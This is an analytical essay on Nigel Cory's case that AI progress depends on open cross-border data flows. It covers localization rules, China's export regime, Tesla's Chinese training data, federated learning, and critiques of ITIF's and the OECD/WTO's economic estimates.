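# Nigel Cory's argument that AI development depends on free cross-border data flows

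## Who Nigel Cory is and what he argues

Nigel Cory is an Australian trade-policy analyst who argues that governments should let data cross their borders with few restrictions. In his recent writing, he bases much of this case on artificial intelligence. He argues that AI developers learn from data from many countries, and that a government that keeps data within its borders makes AI systems worse and more expensive and helps China. The argument grew out of an older dispute over digital trade, meaning the sale of software, online services and other products delivered electronically. Governments that restrict data usually cite privacy, security or the wish to build up their own industry. Cory accepts some of these reasons but regards many of the resulting rules as protectionism.

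Cory comes from a family of outback farmers who exported everything they grew, as he recalled in Crowell & Moring's *Crowell and Moring International Hires IT Foundation Leader*. He spent eight years in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, with postings in Malaysia and Afghanistan, and later worked on trade policy for nearly a decade at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Balbontin and Nagrath (2026), in *Comments of ITIF*, describe ITIF as independent, nonprofit and nonpartisan. In August 2024, the international law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) announced that he had joined its government relations affiliate, which sells advocacy and market-access advice. He is now a director at Crowell Global Advisors, a consultancy that offers clients "strategic advocacy" on technology policy, according to a press release from GlobeNewswire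 (2025). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Nigel Cory, Crowell Global Advisors* (2026) also lists a nonresident fellowship at the National Bureau of Asian Research, a private research institute in Seattle. His earlier texts are therefore think-tank work, while those since August 2024 come from a consultant whose firm advocates for paying clients.

### Data flows and the rules that stop them

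A cross-border data flow is any electronic transfer of data from one country to another. When a shopper in Chile orders shoes from a store in Spain, the shopper's name, address and card details travel with the order. Payroll records sent from a company's Jakarta office to its Tokyo headquarters also count, although the data never leave the company.

Data localization rules require certain data to be stored or processed in the country where they were collected. A hospital under such a rule must keep patient records on servers in the country even if a foreign cloud company would store them more cheaply abroad. A transfer restriction lets data leave the country under certain conditions. For example, a company's Jakarta office may send payroll records to Tokyo once every employee has consented or a regulator has approved. De facto localization occurs when meeting such conditions is so slow, costly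 or uncertain that firms stop trying to send data abroad. The Jakarta office might rent a local server because its lawyers fear a large fine, even though no law requires it to keep its records in Indonesia.

Cory counts this last case as localization. In ITIF's *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (2021), he and Luke Dascoli counted 144 localization measures in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. Both totals include de facto measures, so a count of only the laws that order local storage would be smaller. Cory and Dascoli also warned that the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, could become the world's largest de facto localization framework. Cory (2026) was still using the 2021 count in January 2026, in *Written Testimony of Nigel Cory*, although it doesn't cover the years since 2021.

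Cory and Dascoli sorted the rules into five forms, from bad to worst:

1. Local mirroring. The firm must first store a copy in the country and may then send another abroad.
2. Local storage. The firm must keep the data on machines in the country, though some governments allow processing abroad if the data then come back.
3. De facto local storage and processing. Strict transfer conditions, legal uncertainty and heavy fines make any transfer too risky.
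4. Local storage and processing by law. The government forbids the transfer.
5. Local storage and processing without foreign firms. Discriminatory licences or certificates also keep foreign companies from handling the data at all.

They ranked the rules by effect, so de facto localization ranks above some explicit orders to store data locally. The rules' effects on AI differ widely. A mirroring rule makes a developer pay to store a second copy of the data but leaves the data available for training anywhere, whereas a ban on transfers keeps the data out of every training set abroad. Cory's claim about lost training data therefore applies to only some of the rules he counts as localization.

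### The argument step by step

Cory's January testimony to the trade subcommittee of the U.S. House Committee on Ways and Means contains most of the steps in his argument, which appear in order below.

1. AI models and digital products improve when developers have more data, and more varied data. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, an advisory body to Congress, made the same point in April about Chinese companies, whose language models and recommendation systems depend on "data diversity and volume". (About AI itself.)
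2. Rules that divide data by country reduce both the variety and the quality of what a developer can use. A firm with ten separate national stores of data cannot learn from them together. It loses what Cory calls "learning at scale", and each round of testing and correction takes longer. (About AI itself, and other data-intensive products.)
3. Local processing mandates, local infrastructure requirements and duplicate certification raise unit costs, so the firm can afford fewer rounds of improvement. Small firms suffer most, because these costs are much the same however little one sells. (A general trade argument, applied to AI.)
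4. Digital products cost a great deal to develop and very little to copy. Profit, and with it the money for research, depends on how many markets the seller can reach. (A general trade argument.)
5. Rivals take the markets that American firms lose. Chinese cloud and AI companies combine deep discounts with state-backed finance, and a country that has built on their systems finds it expensive to switch. (A general argument about trade and power.)

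Cory calls digital trade barriers "a tax on scale" because they can raise a firm's costs or reduce its revenue. In a made-up example, a product costs $100 million to develop and brings in $30 million from each of five countries. The firm earns $150 million, which leaves $50 million for the next version. If each country requires a local data center costing $8 million, the surplus falls to $10 million. If instead two countries shut the firm out, revenue falls to $90 million and no longer covers development.

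That calculation doesn't depend on AI and would also hold for accounting software. In the extract from the January hearing in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Four Key Moments* (2026), Cory summed up his case in terms of exports, revenue and research, and mentioned AI in only one phrase, as a reason to hurry. He puts digitally delivered services at $730 billion of the $1.153 trillion in services that the United States exported in 2024, and notes that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together spent $229 billion on research and development in the year to April 2024. But neither figure measures how much research would disappear if a given market closed.

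Cory gives less support for the AI-specific steps of his argument. When he writes that cross-border flows support model training, he cites a 2019 OECD paper on trade and gives no measurement of how much worse a model becomes without one country's data. He also doesn't distinguish between kinds of data there, though he did in April, when he wrote that developers first train language models on publicly available text, while robots need thousands of hours of data from machines working in the real world. A law that keeps bank records in the country hardly affects the public text, but it could matter a good deal to someone building a fraud detector.

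Cory also argues that small national rules add up because digital protectionism is contagious. When a large jurisdiction such as the EU adopts a rule, other governments copy it, often in stricter form, and a firm then has to satisfy all the versions at once. Cory grants that many of these laws pursue legitimate aims in privacy, cloud security and AI, but says that governments regularly use them as cover for industrial policy.

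The last two steps of Cory's argument are reasons for the US government. A government in Jakarta or Brussels may not care that an American company has less to spend on research, and may want its own firms to take over the market. Cory needs a different argument to persuade such a government, and he made one years before AI became central to his case.

### From the location of data to "AI sovereignty"

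ITIF's *The False Appeal of Data Nationalism* (2019) makes that earlier argument. It argues that countries that force firms to store data locally hope for jobs and investment but get little of either, because data become valuable through use and their location adds nothing. A typical data center in the United States created between 5 and 30 permanent jobs, by one property firm's estimate. A $1 billion Apple center in North Carolina created 50 full-time jobs and another 250 support jobs nearby. Every local business that needs cloud services may also pay more for them. The paper mentions AI only briefly, as a tool for running data centers and as a service that firms can rent online.

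ITIF wrote in its 2019 brief that much data is "ubiquitous, low-cost, and widely available". This is in tension with the later claims, because a developer who loses access to one country's data should then often be able to find a substitute. ITIF partly answered this in the brief by arguing that much of the value comes from combining data, and that localization stops companies from pooling records across countries. So the later argument works best for data that nobody can easily replace, such as health records from a particular population, and less well for data in general.

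Cory addressed AI more directly in 2020, in his contribution to a World Economic Forum report on technology in trade. According to ITIF's summary, he argued that data should flow freely across countries and firms so that AI works from the largest possible data set and avoids biased results. The 2026 version of his argument is better because it stresses variety, and even a very large data set can produce biased results if all its records come from one country.

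By 2025 the emphasis had moved to national power. In *The Case for U.S. Leadership on Global Data Governance*, an essay with financial support from the Hinrich Foundation, Cory and Sinha (2025) told the Trump administration that data flows are as foundational to AI as they were to internet search, cloud services and smartphones, and that American leadership in AI would suffer without a policy to protect those flows. They also warned that if the United States takes a closed approach to technology, its allies will be more likely to limit American firms' access and build "sovereign" AI.

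In January 2026, Cory urged Congress to treat restrictive forms of AI sovereignty as the next stage of digital protectionism. AI sovereignty is a state's aim of controlling the data, computing capacity and models on which its use of AI depends. His objections now went well beyond storage rules. He asked the United States to resist forced disclosure by AI companies and to keep developers from needing a separate licence for training data in each country. In April, according to the publication list in ITIF's *Nigel Cory*, he criticized the disclosure requirements in a draft Japanese code on AI and intellectual property. Disclosure requirements do not stop data from crossing borders, so the case against them needs a separate argument.

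### "Trusted" flows and the limits he accepts

Cory now wants something less than completely free data flows. Even in 2021, ITIF treated many common data protection laws as an ordinary cost of business rather than a barrier to trade, and found it entirely acceptable to hold an exporter responsible if someone abroad misuses the data. Cory accepts duties that apply wherever the data go, but opposes rules that tie the data to a place.

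His position has shifted further on security. In the title of an April 2024 article on ITIF's list, he demanded evidence that China was weaponizing American data. A year and a half later, Cory and Sinha wanted the United States and its partners to develop tools to keep sensitive data from "untrustworthy jurisdictions". They also thought other countries could learn from the American rules on bulk personal data, which many compare to export controls. In April 2026 Cory conceded that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing deliberately collects foreign data through Chinese companies. He argued that this matters less than it seems, because Chinese law gives the state access whenever it wants.

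The change follows from his own premise. If foreign data improve AI, then data that flow to China improve Chinese AI, so the premise supports both open flows among allies and restrictions on flows to a rival. Cory therefore argues for trusted data flows, with open transfers among countries that accept common safeguards and limits on transfers to countries that do not. The weak point is the word "trusted". Japan launched the idea in 2019 as Data Free Flow with Trust, and the G7 took it up, with the OECD as secretariat. Cory and Sinha admit that governments have struggled ever since to say what it means in practice, and that many officials define it informally as opposition to Chinese policy. The OECD's work on it covers privacy-enhancing technologies, payment data and clearer information about national rules. This is useful but falls well short of a test for deciding who may have whose data.

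### What he wants governments to do

Cory's oldest demand is for enforceable trade rules. He wants the United States to return to talks on data flows at the World Trade Organization and seek a ban on localization, protection for cross-border transfers and only narrow exceptions for national security. He also wants Congress to pass the Digital Trade Promotion Act, which would write these aims into American law so that a later administration could not simply drop them. Yet existing rules have achieved less than he hopes for. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact, already prohibits localization, but Cory and Sinha note that its members had brought no case against Vietnam, a member that requires it.

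For personal data, Cory prefers the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules system. A company applies for a certificate, an approved auditor checks that it meets a common baseline of privacy protection, and the company can then show that it protects data to that standard in any member country. Member countries keep their different privacy laws. The system began inside Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum that includes China. In 2022 the United States and others decided to take it out of the forum, partly because China opposed its growth, and they launched the global version in June 2025. It then had about a hundred certified companies, covering some 2,000 entities including subsidiaries. Cory and Sinha consider this too few, because a certificate is of little use until many countries recognize it. They counted thirteen participating jurisdictions in October 2025, including Japan, Canada,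 Singapore and Taiwan, and Cory gave the same number in April 2026. He wants American diplomats to bring in India and Indonesia next.

A privacy certificate binds companies but doesn't stop a state from ordering a company to hand over its data. To address this, Cory relies on a declaration that the OECD countries adopted in December 2022, which rejects "unconstrained, unreasonable, arbitrary or disproportionate" government access to personal data. He proposes turning the declaration into checklists, certification criteria and risk ratings for individual countries, creating a separate forum open to states outside the OECD, and drawing up shared criteria for trustworthy cloud providers.

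Cory argues that governments that still require data localization should face pressure. He recommends a public scoreboard of digital barriers, finance and technical help for countries that cooperate, and escalating trade measures against those that single out American firms. He would treat recurring requirements such as localization as trade-restrictive unless they were clearly necessary and proportionate, which puts the burden of proof on the government that wants the rule. He credits the Trump administration's pressure with concessions from several countries, including Indonesia on transfers of personal data, but reports in the same testimony that Indonesia is already trying to backslide.

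## Training data: the case of China

Cory and Sinha call China "the world leader in data localization", yet its best open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the strongest American systems by only some months. If localization harms AI development as Cory describes, the damage should be easiest to see in China. But Cory himself called Chinese cloud and AI providers "more capable, and increasingly innovative" in his January testimony, *Maintaining American Innovation and Technology Leadership* (2026). Part of the explanation is that China's rules mostly limit what data leaves the country and barely restrict some of the data that AI needs.

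### How data leave China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is both a state regulator and an organ of the Communist Party, oversees data transfers. Its rules cover personal information and a category called "important data", and companies may send other data abroad freely. In his April testimony, Cory described three routes for the data that the rules cover:

- **Security assessment.** The regulator examines the transfer itself. Companies need this for important data and for personal information on a large scale.
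- **Standard contract.** The company signs the regulator's clauses with the recipient abroad and files the contract. This route is for medium volumes of personal information.
- **Certification.** An institution with the regulator's approval certifies the company's transfers. This is for smaller volumes, and the detailed rules took effect only in January 2026.

Until March 2024, a company needed a security assessment once it transferred data on more than 100,000 people. The regulator then raised the threshold to 1 million. It also exempted most companies from all three routes if they send non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people, and exempted some transfers needed for trade, contracts or emergencies. A language-learning app that sends the records of 300,000 Chinese users to a foreign head office now needs only a contract or a certificate. But China has 1.09 billion internet users,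 so a successful service soon passes a million. AI developers want data in bulk, so they gain less from the change than most companies.

"Important data" is the harder problem because it has no precise national definition. A regulator can later classify commercial data as important, and the exemptions for personal information then no longer apply. The 2024 rules require companies to identify and declare their important data, but do not require them to apply for an assessment unless a regulator has notified them. A cautious company will keep any doubtful data in China, which is de facto localization. Companies have reason to be cautious, since the authorities penalized Dior in September 2025 for sending personal information to its French parent without approval.

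By June 2025, five free-trade zones had published "negative lists" for 17 sectors, and companies in those zones may export any data not on a list. Cory doubts that this provides much relief, since the zones must still follow the national security classification.

### Which training data the rules affect

A developer in California can copy public text from Chinese web pages to train a language model, and China's export rules do not stop a Chinese developer from copying American pages. Other kinds of data, such as hospital and bank records, are much easier to restrict.

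| Kind of data | Who holds it | Effect of a ban on transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who copies it | Small, while the pages remain open to foreign visitors |
| Street video from cars | Carmakers | Large; public video is a partial substitute |
| Health and genetic records | Hospitals, laboratories | Large where a population has no close substitute |
| Payments and bank records | Banks, payment companies | Large for fraud detection, since fraud crosses borders |
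| Clicks, searches and purchases | Online platforms | Large for recommendation systems |
| Recordings of robots at work | Factories, data centers | Depends on whether the owner publishes them |

Restricted data may be becoming more important. Tim Hwang and Josh Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation argue in rebuilding.tech's *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* that leading developers have already used most or all of the public web and now want proprietary data. If they are right, Cory's argument is stronger for the next generation of systems than for the language models that made AI widely known.

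Hwang and Levine draw a different conclusion from Cory's. They want American trade negotiators to license valuable foreign data for training, where possible on terms that exclude rivals. A government that hears this has a reason to withhold its health or industrial records until someone makes an offer, rather than lose that leverage by making a general promise to let data flow.

In the AI passage of his January testimony, Cory relies only on OECD work from 2019, when the OECD published a long paper and a short brief under the same title. In the long paper, *Trade and Cross-Border Data Flows*, Casalini and López González (2019) classify national rules, survey international agreements and discuss how restrictions may affect consumers and businesses. Their summary mentions no measurement of AI. The brief, *Trade and cross-border data flows* (2019), lists AI and 3D printing as examples of industries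 that data flows support. This is much weaker than Cory's claim that restrictions end up "directly degrading the pace and quality of innovation".

For a better test, a payments company could train the same fraud detector twice, once on all its records and once without those from India, and then compare the two versions' errors in India and elsewhere.

### Tesla's Chinese video

Tesla comes close to a real example. Its driver-assistance system, sold in the United States as Full Self-Driving, learns from video recorded by customers' cars. In 2021, Tesla opened a data center in Shanghai and promised to store data from all cars sold in mainland China inside the country, according to Lin (林, 2026), in *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？*, a report for Tencent's car news service. Tesla's main training computers were in Texas.

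In January 2025, Elon Musk told investors that China would not let Tesla export training video and that the US government would not let it train in China. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*, reported that Tesla instead trained on videos of Chinese streets found on the public internet. Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest challenges. Cars may use them only at certain hours, and drivers who get this wrong receive an automatic fine.

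Tesla released a limited version for Chinese city streets the next month but soon suspended it while it waited for approval. It then began training where the data was, at a center in Shanghai that started work in February 2026, according to Liu (刘, 2026) in *特斯拉上海数据中心"人去楼空"，相关对接团队全部撤离？*. In the same article, Tesla denied a rumor that it had abandoned its data center there. The South China Morning Post described the local training as part of Tesla's push for approval.

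AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) reports that Tesla announced on December 4, 2026, that it would roll out city driving to some models in China. Drivers must still supervise the system, and cars built before 2023 don't qualify. Musk said the day before that Tesla would probably get approval for Full Self-Driving itself that month, though he had missed several earlier targets.

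BYD and the Chinese brands that work with Huawei already offered city-driving systems on many models. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, noted that Huawei, Xpeng and Li Auto had trained their systems entirely on Chinese data, while Tesla was at a disadvantage because it lacked local training computers. Tesla's Chinese sales fell 15 percent in the first ten months of 2026, while the electric-car market as a whole fell 4.7 percent. Software may explain Tesla's larger drop, but so may prices and new models. Other foreign carmakers also had trouble exporting data. Madhyamam Online's *Tesla turns to Chinese data to develop global self driving system* reported that Hyundai, Mazda, Toyota, Volkswagen and Nissan had permission to send some data out of China, but none of it for training AI.

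The case supports Cory's argument because China's rules stopped Tesla from sending data it could not easily replace to its main training center, and the company had to pay for a second one. It is weaker evidence of how much the rules delayed the product, because American restrictions and the wait for Chinese approval also held Tesla back. The harm also fell on a foreign developer, while Chinese carmakers kept their data and gained time, so an official in Beijing could conclude that the policy had worked.

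### What China has instead of open borders

Cory finds damage inside China. The government wants companies to trade data as they trade land or labor, and has set up more than 20 exchanges for this purpose. The oldest, in Guiyang, handled less than 5 million yuan a year before a restructuring. By mid-2023 the exchanges in Guiyang, Shenzhen and Guangzhou had each passed 1 billion yuan. The government valued the whole data industry at 5.86 trillion yuan in 2024, about two thousand times the combined total of those three exchanges.

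Cory blames security rules that make companies afraid to share data. That's plausible, but his own example points to other causes too. When a district of Chongqing suspended its first public sales of data assets in December 2024, lawyers cited unclear ownership, undefined privacy limits and a lack of guidance on transferring public data. Low trading on exchanges also doesn't prove that developers lack data, since a large platform can train on its own data.

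Robotics shows how much a state can do without foreign data. Few recordings of robots doing physical work exist anywhere. By December 2025, China had announced more than 40 state-funded centers to produce them, and about two dozen were running. At one in Hubei province, human operators guide nearly 100 humanoid robots through folding clothes, ironing and wiping tables, hundreds of times a day. The robot maker AgiBot makes about 50,000 data captures a day at its own facility, but Cory doesn't say how long a capture lasts, so the figure is hard to compare with the "thousands of hours" he says these systems need. AgiBot and its competitor Fourier have published some of their data for others to use.

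China also takes in a great deal of data from abroad. Cory sums up its strategy as "control the outflow, expand the inflow". Chinese shopping and video platforms collect data on hundreds of millions of people in Southeast Asia, but he does not quantify how much any Chinese model gained from this data.

Cory gives more specific evidence on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. He reports that Chinese labs used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to collect such answers from American models on an industrial scale. The answers that crossed the border were the product of American training, and no data localization rule would have kept them in the United States.

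Cory could therefore explain China's success in several ways, but each narrows his claim. If Chinese language models are strong because of public text, then localization matters mainly for other kinds of AI. If a home market of a billion users and generous state funding make up for closed borders, then the claim holds mainly for countries that have neither. The explanation that suits him best is that China brings in foreign data, because it keeps his premise that foreign data help. But it also implies that a government acting only in its own interest should keep its data at home while collecting data from other countries.

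That strategy works only while other countries stay open. If they all copied China, each would lose the inflow of data, which is a good reason for the binding rules Cory wants. He could also argue that Chinese AI would be even better without localization. The gap of a few months isn't enough to tell, because American limits on chip exports also hold China back.

Small countries have the most to lose from copying China's restrictions on data flows. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, a country of 5 million people has about 50 patients, too few to train most AI models, while China has about 14,000. The small country's researchers need foreign records, and foreign hospitals may refuse to share theirs if they get nothing back. A small country also has less power over companies. Tesla built a training center in Shanghai because China is the world's largest car market. In a country of 5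 million, it would more likely sell a driving system that was not trained on the local bus lanes, or not sell one at all.

### Training without moving the data

Developers can avoid part of the problem by sending the model to the data. In federated learning, a coordinator gives each site a copy of the model. Each site trains its copy on its own records and returns only the new weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The coordinator averages the weights and sends the result out for another round of training.

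Suppose a hospital in Jakarta trains a shared model on 30,000 records and one in Tokyo trains it on 10,000. After one round, one of the model's weights is 0.8 in Jakarta and 0.4 in Tokyo. Jakarta has three quarters of the records, so the new shared value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Real training repeats this calculation for millions or billions of weights, and no patient record leaves either hospital.

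Candelon, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How AI can enable cross-border data sharing in a fragmenting world*, also suggest sharing other products of training, including embeddings and synthetic data. Embeddings are lists of numbers that capture the main features of a record. Synthetic data are invented records with the same patterns as real ones, such as imaginary bank customers who spend like actual customers. Banks in several countries could use either to improve fraud detection without exposing anyone's account. But Candelon and colleagues report no test of how well this works across borders, and concede that regulators tend to treat these products like raw data.

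The methods have technical limits too. An attacker can sometimes recover details of the original records from weights or embeddings. Synthetic data tend to miss rare cases, which often matter most in fraud detection and medicine. Each site needs its own computers, and all sites must use the same data format. Tesla's Shanghai center, the closest large example from 2026, is better evidence of the cost of local training than of the benefits of sharing. Neither Lin nor Liu reports whether what Tesla's system learns there improves its cars elsewhere.

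In April, Cory recommended something similar for the United States, a network called the National Industrial Robotics Data Foundry through which manufacturers would train robots together. Members would share model weights and anonymized data, but raw data would never leave their own systems. He wants to base the network at the ARM Institute, a manufacturing consortium with more than 450 members, and to add five to eight regional sites where small companies could use robots they can't afford. The federal standards agency would write a common data format.

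The foundry proposal weakens Cory's argument about "learning at scale", because hundreds of companies would learn together while keeping their data separate. He could fairly reply that they would all work under one country's law, whereas a company may need permission to send even model weights across a border. Cory warns that China could classify AI training data and model data as "important", and a company would then need a security assessment even to share what its model had learned.

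### When the data strengthen a rival

The US government has already acted to keep American data from strengthening a rival. In February 2024, President Biden ordered limits on the transfer of sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", notably China. The government warned in the order that these countries could use bulk personal data to develop AI and use it to find targets for espionage or blackmail. *The Executive Action on Sensitive Bulk and Government-Related Data Sales*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the order a "sea change" because it gave the US government its first power to block transfers of personal data to particular destinations. A critic at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, thought the order might well be ineffective or even counterproductive.

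The Justice Department implemented the order through a regulation known as the bulk data rule. It restricts transactions that would give countries of concern, or people and companies linked to them, access to government-related data or large sets of Americans' sensitive data. According to Cory and Sinha, the remaining duties to vet partners, carry out audits and file reports would begin on October 6, 2025. The rule restricts transfers based on their destination and doesn't require companies to store data in the United States.

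Cory was skeptical at first. In a statement that ITIF (2024) released on the day of the order, he agreed that adversaries shouldn't be able to buy sensitive American data but asked the administration to explain its evidence before it wrote new rules. Five weeks later, in ITIF's *If China Is Weaponizing Access to U.S. Data* (2024), he asked for declassified intelligence, case studies and details of how, and how often, Beijing obtains data from companies. He described the legal analyses showing that Chinese firms can hardly refuse their government as "fair and accurate, but insufficient" to justify such sweeping laws.

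By April 2026, Cory treated much the same legal analysis as nearly enough proof. He had lowered his standard, and the evidence he had asked for in 2024 was still missing. The lower standard has some justification, because a government that waits for proof of a secret program may not act until the data are gone. But the same reasoning would let any government block data transfers to another country, including the United States, because of that country's surveillance laws.

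Cory and Sinha call it ironic that the United States and others have adopted parts of China's approach. The U.S. rule can also stop only some of what helps Chinese AI. It covers personal and government-related data, but not public web text or most of the answers that Chinese labs collected from American models.

Trusted flows among allies are also difficult because each ally has to keep the data from going on to China. The Philippines already belongs to the privacy certification system that Cory wants to expand, and he wants Indonesia to join next. He cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that Chinese platforms held about half of the e-commerce market across Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines in 2024. Companies that he says cannot refuse Beijing therefore already hold data on millions of shoppers there.

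## Cloud markets and competitiveness: the cost estimates and Europe's sovereign cloud rules

Cory has an estimate of how data restrictions affect an economy, but not of how much worse AI becomes without foreign data. In the 2021 ITIF report, he and Luke Dascoli estimated that each one-point rise in a country's data restrictiveness index (DRI), a score from 0 to 6, lowers output by 7 percent and productivity by 2.9 percent over five years, and raises prices by 1.5 percent. The IT Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies, helped pay for the report.

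The count of 144 localization measures that Cory still uses also comes from this report. China alone had 29 of them, and governments were considering another 38. Newer counts cover different things. *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures*, an OECD paper, found 100 measures in force across 40 countries by early 2023, more than two-thirds of which combined local storage with a ban on transfers. The total is lower than ITIF's because the OECD counts only explicit orders to store or process data locally. In *A Preliminary Mapping of Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Flow of Non-Personal Data*, López González, Del Giovane and Ferencz (2025) found 124 measures affecting non-personal data and thought more than half were likely to hinder trade. OECD researchers agree with Cory that localization is spreading, but nobody has repeated his count.

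### How ITIF arrived at 7 percent

Cory and Dascoli built their estimate in four steps:

1. They scored each country by averaging several OECD indicators of how heavily it regulates its markets. This average is the DRI.
2. They measured how much each industry depends on data, using the logarithm of its software spending per worker in the United States in 2013.
3. They multiplied the two numbers, so that a restrictive country's telecom companies get a high score and its farms a low one.
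4. They compared this score with each industry's output, productivity and prices a year later, in 28 developed OECD countries.

For output, the equation is:

ln(output) = a + θ × (DRI × software intensity) + country-year effect + industry-year effect + error

ITIF estimates θ at −0.073, which it interprets as a 7 percent loss of output for each one-point rise in the DRI, since exp(−0.073) − 1 ≈ −0.07. China's DRI rose by 0.25 between 2013 and 2018, which implies a quarter of that loss, or about 1.75 percent. ITIF reports a 1.7 percent loss, along with a 0.7 percent fall in productivity and a 0.4 percent rise in prices.

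### What the 7 percent measures

The DRI contains little information about data rules. Up to 2013, it is the average of two OECD indicators, one for administrative barriers to startups and one for regulatory opacity. A government that makes it easier to start a business therefore lowers its DRI, even if it bans every transfer of data abroad. The OECD then changed its indicators, so ITIF built the 2018 scores from five others, including rules on contact with interest groups and barriers in network industries. The correlation between the 2013 and 2018 scores is only 0.51, and some of China's rise may come from the change in indicators.

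ITIF considered a closer measure, the OECD's index of restrictions on digital services trade, but chose the older indicators because the digital index began only in 2014 and varied little between countries. Choosing indicators with more variation is statistically reasonable, but most of the added variation is in general red tape.

The country-year effect is a more serious problem. It gives France in 2010, for example, its own baseline, which absorbs everything that affected all French industries equally that year. That includes a recession, but also any harm that data rules did to the whole economy. The regression therefore only compares industries within the same country. If one industry has a software intensity of 3 and another has 1, ITIF's coefficient implies that a one-point rise in the DRI lowers the first industry's output by about 14 percent relative to the second's. The first may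 have shrunk, or it may have stood still while the second grew. The estimate would be the same either way, although the country became poorer only in the first case.

The 7 percent also applies only to an industry whose software intensity is 1. Because intensity is a logarithm, that means $2.72 of software per worker if it is measured in dollars, and $2,718 if it is measured in thousands of dollars. Changing the unit leaves θ the same, since the country-year effect absorbs the difference, but it changes which industry loses 7 percent. So the estimate may show that software-heavy industries do relatively badly in heavily regulated countries, but not that a whole economy loses 7 percent.

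The loss is in gross output, which is everything an industry produces, including what it sells at home, such as a haircut in Lyon. ITIF is therefore wrong to describe it as a loss of trade.

ITIF then applied the result to China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, which were outside its sample. It defended this by citing the result's statistical significance and the model's controls, but a result that is significant among rich countries may not hold in Indonesia. The South African figures are also slightly inconsistent. ITIF states that the country's DRI rose by 1.0 point, which should mean a loss of about 7 percent, but it reports 9.1 percent. That loss would require a rise of about 1.3 points. ITIF's productivity and price figures for South Africa imply the same rise, so the stated 1.0 is probably the error.

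None of this measures AI. The regression data end in 2013 and the country scores end in 2018, before companies sold large language models to the public. Cory can cite the report as weak evidence that regulation hurts data-intensive industries, but not as evidence for his claims about AI models.

### The OECD and WTO study

The OECD and WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) tries to measure the benefits of data rules as well as the costs. Customers may buy more from a foreign company if they trust it with their data, and rules that protect the data can create that trust.

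The economists estimated the cost of transfer restrictions from trade flows and the OECD's digital services index. They estimated the benefits, as well as the cost of local storage, from an online questionnaire that 85 businesses in 32 economies completed in 2022. On average, these businesses expected open rules with safeguards to raise their data management costs by 9.5 percent and their sales by 13.5 percent. They expected a local storage rule to raise data management costs by 16 percent, or by about 55 percent if it came with a ban on transfers. The economists then put the estimates into the WTO's simulation of the world economy, which uses 2017 data.

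They ran eight scenarios. The first four change the rules on transfers and the last four change the rules on localization.

| Change in the rules | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All countries remove their rules on transfers | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Countries with no rules or very strict ones adopt safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Rival blocs restrict transfers to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
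| All countries allow transfers only case by case | −8.45% | −4.53% |
| All countries remove localization | +0.26% | +0.18% |
| All countries require a local copy but allow transfers | +0.19% | +0.04% |
| All countries require local storage and ban transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.95% | −0.56% |
| All countries do so in every sector | −8.49% | −4.63% |

Removing all rules on data flows makes the world poorer in this model. Trade costs fall by 2.31 percent, but customers' willingness to pay falls by 3.35 percent, and the OECD concludes that the loss of trust outweighs the savings. This supports the trusted flows that Cory now advocates and counts against the view that fewer rules are always better.

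The study gives less support to Cory's complaints about local storage. Removing every localization measure in the world would add only 0.18 percent to GDP. Requiring a local copy everywhere would raise GDP slightly, because countries that now ban transfers would have to relax their rules. (The executive summary instead gives a small loss for this scenario.) The large losses come from bans on transfers in every sector. Cory uses "localization" for both kinds of rule, so a reader can easily assume that local storage requirements cost as much as transfer bans.

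The benefits are the least certain part because they rest on what 85 businesses thought would happen, and about a third of respondents said they didn't know. The economists call the scenarios hypothetical and warn against treating the results as precise, but the results are still useful for judging the scale of other estimates. ITIF attributes a 9.1 percent loss of output in South Africa to five years of tighter rules. That is twice the share of GDP that the world would lose in the scenario where every country all but closes its borders to data. Output and GDP are different measures, but the gap is hard to believe.

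The study also cites Sun and Trefler (2023), who found that adopting AI raises a service's number of foreign users tenfold, but that the effect is half as large where the users' country strongly restricts data flows. This finding fits Cory's argument about market access better than anything in his own report. It concerns how widely companies can sell AI, not whether foreign data make the AI better.

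### Europe's sovereign cloud rules

Sovereign cloud rules can close a market even if data may cross the border freely, because they also limit who may run the computers. A large cloud company runs much the same software everywhere and can move some work to wherever it has idle machines. Suppose European customers need 10,000 AI chips by day and 3,000 by night, and American customers need the same at opposite hours. One shared pool would need 13,000 chips, while two separate clouds would need 20,000, and somebody would have to pay for the extra 7,000. A separate cloud may also need its own staff, security certificates and copies of each AI model.

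The European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025. Cory told Congress in January that the framework "expressly restricts market access for U.S. cloud providers" and listed it among steps that broke the EU's trade commitments to the United States. On June 3, 2026, the Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), the proposal aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, support European cloud and AI technology, and help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is safe from foreign control.

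The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) would sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. McDermott's *The EU's Proposed CADA* (2026) explains that the requirements cover the data's location, foreign governments' access to it, cybersecurity certification and EU control. The act was still a proposal in August 2026, and it will become law only if the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text.

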